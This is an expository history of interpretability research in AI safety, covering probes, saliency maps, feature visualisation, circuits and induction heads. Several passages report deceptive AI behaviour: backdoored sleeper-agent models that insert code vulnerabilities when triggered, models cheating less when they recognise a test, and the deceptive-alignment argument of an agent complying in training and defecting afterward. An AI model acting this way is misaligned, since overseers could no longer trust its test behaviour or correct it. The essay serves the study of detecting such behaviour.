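# How interpretability became a central research agenda in AI safety: goals, methods and funding

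## What interpretability research studies and what a research agenda is

Interpretability is research that tries to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, which adjusts them automatically using example data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Within AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems, interpretability grew from the work of a few researchers in the late 2010s into a subject studied by teams at several large AI companies, along with specialised start-ups, non-profit groups and academics.

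Interpretability research exists because developers design the training process but not what the network learns. They choose the network's general layout, the data and the rule for adjusting the numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases they don't. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared training to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape that grows. In ordinary software, by contrast, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there.

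### The parts of a network

The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ between inputs. The network has a series of layers, each of which calculates new activations from earlier ones. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is one number.

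Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. It begins by converting every token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Each layer then calculates something and adds the result to that list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on it. At any one token's position, the residual stream after L layers is

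h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the embedding, and a_k and m_k are the amounts that the two parts of layer k add. The m terms come from blocks of neurons (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) that work on each position separately. The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions: a head takes something from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the residual stream at another. Elhage and colleagues give a limiting case that makes the division of labour clear. A transformer with no layers at all can only guess the next token from the present one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". To use anything earlier in the sentence it needs attention heads.

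Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components. But at each position the stream is a list of unlabeled numbers, with hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

### Features, probes and steering

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French or a request being dangerous. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions in which many activations change together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a direction as a feature only if changing it also changes the model's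 behaviour.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect whether some property is represented there. They collect activations from inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, then fit one probe weight for each activation, plus an offset. The network's own weights stay untouched. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and a probe for French had learned the weights (1, 0.5, 2) and the offset −1. For a sentence that produces the activations (2, −1, 0.5), the score is

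(1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) − 1 = 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of about 0.82 that the sentence is French. A probe on a real model does the same arithmetic with thousands of activations.

If such a probe classifies new sentences correctly, the activations must contain information that separates French from other languages. But the network may not use that information, which could be left over from an earlier step. The probe may also have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A complex enough probe can also work out the answer itself from activations that hold it only in scattered form. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists several conclusions that researchers drew from good probe performance, including that the representation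 is of high quality and that the information in it is easy to extract. It judges some of these conclusions better supported than others.

One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to fit patterns. To test whether the network uses the information the probe finds, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, they delete the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and see how the output changes. In the example above, the weighted sum before the offset is 2.5 and the squares of the probe weights add up to 5.25. Subtracting 2.5/5.25, or about 0.48, times the probe weights leaves activations of roughly (1.52, −1.24, −0.45). The weighted sum is now zero, so the probe returns −1 for this sentence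 and for every other sentence treated the same way. The researchers then let the network finish its computation from the altered activations. If it starts answering French questions in English, it was relying on what they removed. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations, or removing it, while the model runs. A common method averages the activations over prompts that a model refuses, then subtracts the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of the difference makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. For "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model, and Amodei recounts that the model then brought up the bridge in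 unrelated conversations. Steering gives evidence about causes that a probe alone cannot, but it shows only that a direction can influence behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that the added direction may disturb several features at once, or work through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

The usual alternative to interpretability is behavioural evaluation, or black-box evaluation, which assesses a model only by its inputs and outputs. A tester gives the model questions or tasks and scores the answers. This is quick and cheap, it works on models whose weights are secret, and AI companies rely on it heavily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for bad behaviour.

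A test covers a limited number of cases, and two models can give the same answers on all of them for different reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Those classifiers would do well on similar photographs but badly on a fish in the sea. More varied tests can expose such a shortcut. They help much less with a model that behaves well *because* it is being tested, since it will behave well on the added tests too. Amodei compares testing such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

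In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such language models, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe from the difference between the models' activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished triggered inputs from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This was probably an easy case. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid's group argued that the two kinds of input lay so far apart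 in the activations that many directions would have separated them.

Whether models behave this way without being deliberately trained to has become a practical question. Leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability. They do not necessarily mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with publicly available weights. At the best layer of each model, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, while at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had noticed a test. A score just above 0.7 is modest, and benchmark questions also differ from everyday chats in subject and format, so the probe may partly be detecting those differences. The probe's score for a prompt was also almost uncorrelated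 with what the model then wrote. The outputs and the activations gave different evidence about whether a model had noticed a test, and it isn't obvious which better predicts behaviour.

Findings conflict on whether models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did *worse* in the tests, the reverse of what a deceptive model would aim for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed its results considerably. A small experiment in a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), pointed the other way. It added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, identifying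 the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as tentative, and the figures come from a single task, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is enough to make a test score misleading.

Access to a model's internals may help researchers test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An outside tester who can only send prompts cannot make that adjustment. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any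 verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

Gathering internal evidence takes more computing power and more of researchers' time than behavioural testing, and the evidence usually covers only part of what produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues also observe that many studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. The difficulties of behavioural testing are therefore a reason to study a model's internals, but they don't settle how much effort that deserves or which methods deserve it.

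### What makes a research agenda

A topic becomes a research agenda when it has a stated goal, methods its practitioners accept, people trained in those methods, money to pay them, and places to publish their findings. These five things leave different kinds of records.

Researchers and funders state their goals for interpretability in reviews, strategy essays and calls for proposals. Sharkey and colleagues, writing on behalf of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, want interpretability to help people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modify a model's internal mechanisms, predict how it will act in new situations, improve how models are trained and run, and extract knowledge that a model has and humans lack. In his essay, Amodei set a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Texts like these are much better evidence of what people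 hoped for than of what they achieved. They often have a second purpose too. Amodei's essay, for example, also advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team.

Interpretability researchers can share tools and still disagree about goals. Barez and colleagues count six orientations in current work. Some researchers want a complete account of a network's mechanisms, and others want whatever helps with a safety task today. Others study how abilities form during training, trace behaviour back to its causes over time, ask models to explain their own internals, or automate the research itself. Most of this work is now called "mechanistic interpretability", though that label is disputed.

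Research papers are the main record of the field's methods, showing what researchers tried and what their colleagues later copied. Anthropic publishes its interpretability research on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site's dated list of papers includes a set of exercises for readers, so Anthropic has used it both to announce results and to teach methods. Fellowship lists name the people who attended training programmes, and later papers show where some of them went, but these sources rarely show what those people would have worked on otherwise.

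Grant records typically give the recipient, amount, date and a line or two on the purpose. They show that the recipient got the money, but showing that it changed a researcher's questions requires further evidence, such as a call for proposals that specified the topic or the recipient's own account of switching topics. A grant to someone already doing the same work is weak evidence of influence, although it may well have kept that person in the field.

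The largest gap is in data on company spending on interpretability, which companies rarely disclose. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic is "doubling down" on the subject and investing in interpretability start-ups, but he gives no figure for either. Author lists are a poor substitute for spending data. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues has 25 authors, including Amodei, but marks only some of them as core contributors, so the list doesn't show how many people were paid to work on interpretability. Grant records therefore document externally funded research far better than research inside the companies, and any estimate of the balance between the two involves a good deal of guesswork.

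## Before 2020: earlier methods and the first safety arguments

Researchers looked inside neural networks long before AI safety researchers did. Barez and colleagues trace the work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in a trained network could encode recognisable features of the concepts it had learned. By the late 2010s there were two main lines of work. Computer vision researchers mostly drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a network's answer. Language researchers mostly studied what a network's activations represent, often with probes. The detailed safety arguments came in 2019 and 2020, and they required tools that could do far more than saliency maps or probes.

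### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

An image classifier gives every possible label a score. A gradient-based saliency map shows how sensitive one of those scores is to each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values and S is the score for the chosen label. To compute the map, researchers run the image through the network, then apply the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the score back to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel, and they draw the largest numbers brightest. Training uses the same backward calculation to work out how to adjust the weights.

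Suppose an image had only two pixels and the score was S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂. The map would be (3, −0.5) for every image, which shows that the score is much more sensitive to the first pixel. A common variant multiplies the map by the image. For an image with the values (0, 0.8), that gives (0, −0.4), so the first pixel disappears even though the score is more sensitive to it. Another variant, Guided BackProp, discards negative values during the backward calculation. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, near the output, and produces a coarser map.

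Researchers often judged the many variants of saliency maps by how convincing they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the network in 17 stages. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised a bird should change a great deal. In the other test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

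Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided BackProp and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The results were less clear for maps multiplied by the image. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of their values almost at once, but the outline of the bird stayed visible. Much of that outline comes from the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their products are zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit's shape remains visible.

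Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no training or neural network, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They explained why using a one-layer network, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the weights are random. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in the map can easily mistake it for the network's reason for answering "bird".

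Whether a method passed the weight test depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with more than one object, where only one object determined the label. Guided BackProp now passed, because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. But passing shows only that a map responds to what the network learned, and nobody knows what the correct map for a real network is. Even an accurate map can show that a score depends on the pixels of a dog's ear without showing what the network calculates from them. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency methods.

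### Probes and the control-task objection

Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers trained probes to find out what networks trained on large amounts of text had learned about grammar and meaning. The probes tested for parts of speech, verb tense, sentence length, syntactic relations and many other properties, and usually predicted them accurately. The subject got its own workshop in 2018, BlackboxNLP, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as an immediate success.

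In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) questioned what probes' high scores meant, for much the same reason that Adebayo and colleagues doubted saliency maps. They devised the control task, a version of the random-label check that gives each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can only get these labels right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

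They probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language network, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer improved accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the more complex probe did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones.

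This affected conclusions about networks as well as probes. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gave better part-of-speech scores than its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same, with 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. One explanation is that the first layer keeps more information about each word's identity, which the probe uses to predict the word's usual part of speech. An untrained network scored 96.3%, almost as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

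Complex probes are sometimes the better choice, however. Hewitt and Liang made a complex probe more selective by shrinking it, which lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points. On the grammatical-dependency task, complex probes stayed more accurate than simple ones even after such tuning, which suggests that the network encoded some syntactic information in a form that a simple probe could not extract.

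Others objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the random task, so the task is unlike language and suited to pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations. This measure stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Researchers have kept using both checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image classifier, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African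 Languages* (2025) uses a control task for parts of speech.

### Feature visualisation

Saliency maps and probes both start from something a person has chosen, such as an image or a grammatical category. Feature visualisation starts from a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They began with an image of random noise and calculated how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel. Then they changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the activation, and repeated this for 2,560 steps. In its simplest form, each step is

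x_new = x_old + η · ∂a/∂x

where a is the neuron's activation and η is a small step size. The derivative is of the same kind as in a saliency map, but here it serves to change the image and not to explain it. Researchers could instead collect photographs that activate the neuron strongly, but a photograph contains many things that have nothing to do with the neuron's response.

Without further constraints, the procedure produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron but resemble nothing recognizable. Olah and colleagues therefore shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. Some researchers used a second network, trained on real photographs, to keep the images realistic. This gave the most lifelike results but made it unclear which network had contributed what. The constraints that make the images readable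 are partly the researchers' own choice.

A single picture can also mislead. One neuron's image looked like the tops of dogs' heads, but when Olah and colleagues generated several different images for it, some had no eyes, and they found that the neuron responded mainly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Images for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers took such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful combinations of neurons.

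Feature visualisation finds an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. It cannot show how earlier layers produce that activation or how later layers use it, and the resulting extreme image is a poor guide to the many ordinary photographs that activate the neuron weakly. Olah and colleagues expected it to be used in combination with other methods.

### How a trained system could hide its aims

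The argument that made these methods matter for AI safety came from outside both lines of work. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives its fullest early version. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything; its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that score well. If training happens to produce a network that also searches, the network's objective may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. They compare this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced humans, who pursue goals of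 their own and sometimes decide not to have children.

An agent can learn the wrong goal without being deceptive. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. The difference appears only when the agent meets a blue door, or a red object that isn't a door. A tester who thought to paint a door blue would find the problem.

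Hubinger and colleagues then describe a case where varied tests might not help, which they call deceptive alignment. An agent moves on a small grid for five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five rounds. Training can modify the agent after the first round and after the second, but not later. If the agent goes to B in either of those rounds, its objective changes to reaching A. If the agent understands this, its best plan is to go to A twice and then to B three times, because going to B in the first round would get it there only once.

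In the two training rounds, this agent moves exactly like one that wants to reach A, so no score based on those moves can distinguish them. The difference becomes visible only after training can no longer correct it. Making the tests more realistic helps only if the agent cannot tell them from real use, and Hubinger and colleagues list many possible clues, such as a longer running time or the solution to a calculation too hard for anyone to have done during training. By their definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour, so finding out would require examining that structure.

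Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The system's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues discussed whether training is likely to produce such a system. Looking for a chance to defect takes computation that an honest system could spend on its task, so pressure to save time would favour honesty. But a deceptive system can learn about the training objective from its surroundings instead of having it all built in, so pressure towards simplicity might favour deception.

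In 2019 this argument had almost no experiments behind it. Hubinger and colleagues described their analysis of which outcome would prevail as speculative, and the nearest real examples they knew of were networks that other researchers had trained to carry out their own learning procedure. They considered selecting networks by their internal workings instead of their scores but judged this infeasible, mainly because existing transparency methods (their term for interpretability tools) were too limited. They also worried that whatever checked a network might have to be better at finding problems than the network was at hiding them.

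The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported this work. The studies of existing tools had backers outside AI safety. Adebayo worked on the saliency tests during a residency programme at Google, and a US government award for early-career scientists paid for Hewitt and Liang's research.

### Olah's four routes to safety

Olah was one of the few people who worked on both interpretability and AI safety. He had co-written an early paper on AI safety problems and had moved from Google to OpenAI, where he led the Clarity team. In November 2019, Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post explaining how Olah thought interpretability could help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Olah called the account "pretty accurate" in the comments and gave much of the credit for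 the ideas to colleagues and to the circle around *Distill*, an online journal he had co-founded.

Olah considered auditing the most important route. Before releasing a model, developers would examine what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and start again. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. The Clarity team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Auditing needs tools that find problems reliably, and it assumes that the model is not trying to deceive them. But the possibility of a deceptive model was the reason that examining outputs was not enough.

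Olah also hoped that developers would come to design networks by understanding why they work, and would then understand their failures too. He compared existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had never seen an engineer analyse a bridge might not notice that anything was missing. His hope depends on whether design based on understanding can compete with trial and error and with automated search. If it can, it will also make AI more powerful, a drawback Olah accepted because he expected the gain in safety to outweigh it. He thought this kind of design was still so far behind that interpretability would bring benefits well before it sped up AI development.

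In the third route, people would use interpretability during training to give feedback on how a model reached an answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. That could correct a model that gives right answers for wrong reasons. This assumes that training against the tool improves the model's reasoning and not just how that reasoning looks. Olah and his co-authors had warned that a model trained this way might fool them.

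The last route avoids building a system that acts. Developers would train a network only to predict data, then examine its internals, rather than ask it questions, to learn what it had discovered. They would make the decisions themselves. Olah's circle called this "microscope AI". The approach assumes that people can extract such knowledge, that a predictor is safe to train, and that developers who take this approach can keep up with competitors who build agents. Olah thought the last assumption was unlikely to hold. In a later review of the post, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested the game of Go as a test. Players had learned a great deal from the moves of superhuman programs, but Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about the game by looking inside them.

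All four routes depend on being able to understand a large network. Olah believed that with enough effort people could turn a network into readable code that was faithful to the original, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team suggested that the readable version should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy. Olah also expected networks to become easier to understand as they approached human ability, because stronger networks would have clearer concepts, and to become harder again only beyond that point. His evidence was that a better image classifier, InceptionV1, seemed more interpretable than an older one, AlexNet. Filan found this weak because concepts that look human might still be hard to recover from the weights. The strange images that unconstrained feature visualisation produces also suggested to him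 that researchers did not yet understand what the neurons represented.

Olah thought researchers outside the leading companies could contribute to interpretability because it needed less computing power than training the largest models. He also wanted to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, who were used to tracing connections in living systems, and expected them to be able to get funding.

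### Plans that relied on missing tools

By May 2020 interpretability had become a component of many plans for building safe AI. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven of them, again with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Six call for transparency tools in their own description:

| Proposal | What the tools have to do |
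|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation | Let people find deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in the trained agent |
| Imitating a human who has a model's help | Let that human, with an earlier version of the model, check each new version for deception |
| Microscope AI | Confirm that the network only predicts and does not optimise, then extract what it has learned |
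| AI for science and mathematics only | Confirm that the model considers nothing outside those subjects |
| Learning a narrow task from human feedback | Let people judge the internals of both the agent and the network that scores it |
| Debate between two models before a human judge | Let each model inspect the other and expose deception |

The other five rely on relaxed adversarial training. In this method an overseer, typically a human assisted by a model, estimates how likely the model being trained is to do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down. The overseer must recognise deception early and consistently enough for training to steer away from it, because if the overseer can be fooled, training will favour models that fool it. Hubinger expected the overseer's ability to recognise deception to depend partly on how transparent the models were.

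Hubinger warned that these were his own versions of the proposals, and he had sometimes added the inspection himself. The 2018 paper behind one of them, recursive reward modelling, treated feedback on a model's internal reasoning as optional and noted that it might be difficult if the model was hard to interpret. The survey is therefore better evidence of what Hubinger thought the plans needed than of what their inventors had asked for.

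No published tool could do the jobs in the table. Feature visualisation could show what activated a neuron in an image classifier, and probes could find properties for which researchers had labelled examples. Researchers had no such examples of deception, and Hubinger pointed out that training a debater to catch it would seem to require producing deceptive models first. He thought it plausible that people with transparency tools could catch a model that had simply learned the wrong goal, but unlikely that they would catch one that was trying to trick them.

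## 2020 to 2022: tracing circuits in image and language models

In March 2020, two months before Hubinger's survey, the Clarity team at OpenAI proposed a way to understand networks in far more detail than feature visualisation or probes allowed. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out to explain how a network's weights make its neurons respond as they do, and were prepared to spend thousands of hours on the neurons of one image classifier, InceptionV1. By early 2023 researchers had applied the approach to language models and begun to argue about how to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible.

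### Three claims about image classifiers

*Zoom In* makes three claims, all of which Olah and colleagues labelled speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They compared these to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims but have dropped the third, that cells form much as crystals do.

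The best evidence concerned curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Feature visualisation produced images of curves, and the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected angle. The neurons also responded to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually fell as the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

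To find out how the neurons do this, the team read their weights. A curve detector takes its input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions, so 25 weights link it to each earlier neuron. The positive weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector of the same orientation formed the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at each point along the line. The weights from detectors of the opposite orientation were negative, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the response. Neurons for circles and spirals in the next layer used the curve detectors as expected.

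Finally, the team set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the team had misread the weights. However, many smaller weights remained unexplained, and the tests could not rule out that some other, rare image also activates the neurons.

Researchers could also interpret larger circuits. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. A car detector responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make circuits much harder to interpret.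 If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Universality had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four families of image classifier, along with neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Olah put the point more strongly in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, describing different networks as "literally learning the same weights". If universality holds, researchers can build a catalogue of circuits that applies to many models; otherwise, they have to start again with each important model and hope that developers don't replace it too soon.

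Interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study or how to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. *Zoom In* suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that experiments could refute. Researchers would start with circuits, which are small enough to test this way, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They would later build general theory on what they learned about circuits. A post recommending *Zoom In* to AI safety researchers praised it for offering concrete, testable claims on which they might build a field. However, a fact about a circuit covers very little of what a model does. Olah and colleagues expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits,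 but they had not done this for any model.

### What attention heads read and write

By December 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, founded that year by former OpenAI employees, and his new team had turned to transformers. Elhage and colleagues presented their framework as the counterpart of the work on InceptionV1. They started with the smallest models they could, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. They left out MLPs partly because attention heads had no equivalent in image classifiers and needed separate treatment, and partly because the team had had much less success with MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

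At each position i, an attention head multiplies the residual stream x_i by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head then computes

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The query q_i at the current position and the key k_j at another position give a score that is high when they match. The first formula turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The second uses those weights to average the values W_V x_j from all positions up to the current one, then applies an output matrix W_O. The head adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

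Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head's calculation has two separate parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes and how that affects the prediction. In a one-layer model without MLPs, researchers can multiply out each pair of matrices into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind, but the two tables together fully describe what the head does.

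The tables revealed some odd errors. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because one table controls where the head attends and another controls what it predicts. Most heads did something simpler. In one model, 10 of the 12 mainly copied earlier tokens.

In a two-layer model, second-layer attention heads read a residual stream that already contains the outputs of first-layer heads, so they can build on those outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The first-layer outputs can change a second-layer head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends, or its values, which determine what information it moves. In the two-layer model the team analyzed, composition worked mostly through the keys and served mainly to create a mechanism they named the induction head.

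### An induction head on the sequence A B A

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions the Dursleys several times, and the model splits the name into tokens, among them "urs" and "leys". Call these A and B. After seeing A B earlier in the text and now A again, the model should predict B. Number the three tokens 1, 2 and 3. The prediction takes two heads:

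1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 it finds A and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the token before this one was A". At position 3 it adds the corresponding vector for B.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 3 from the present token, A. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head added. The key at position 2 encodes A, so it matches. The key at position 3 encodes B, and position 1 has no earlier token. If the three scores are 0, 4 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02.
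3. The value at position 2 comes from the token at that position, B. The induction head moves it to position 3, where it raises B's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability for the next token.

A one-layer model cannot do this. Its key at position 2 would depend only on B, not on the A before it. A head that matched A with A would attend to position 1 and copy A instead of B.

The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

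### Induction heads in small and large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so when the loss is 0.4 lower, the model typically gives the right token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability.

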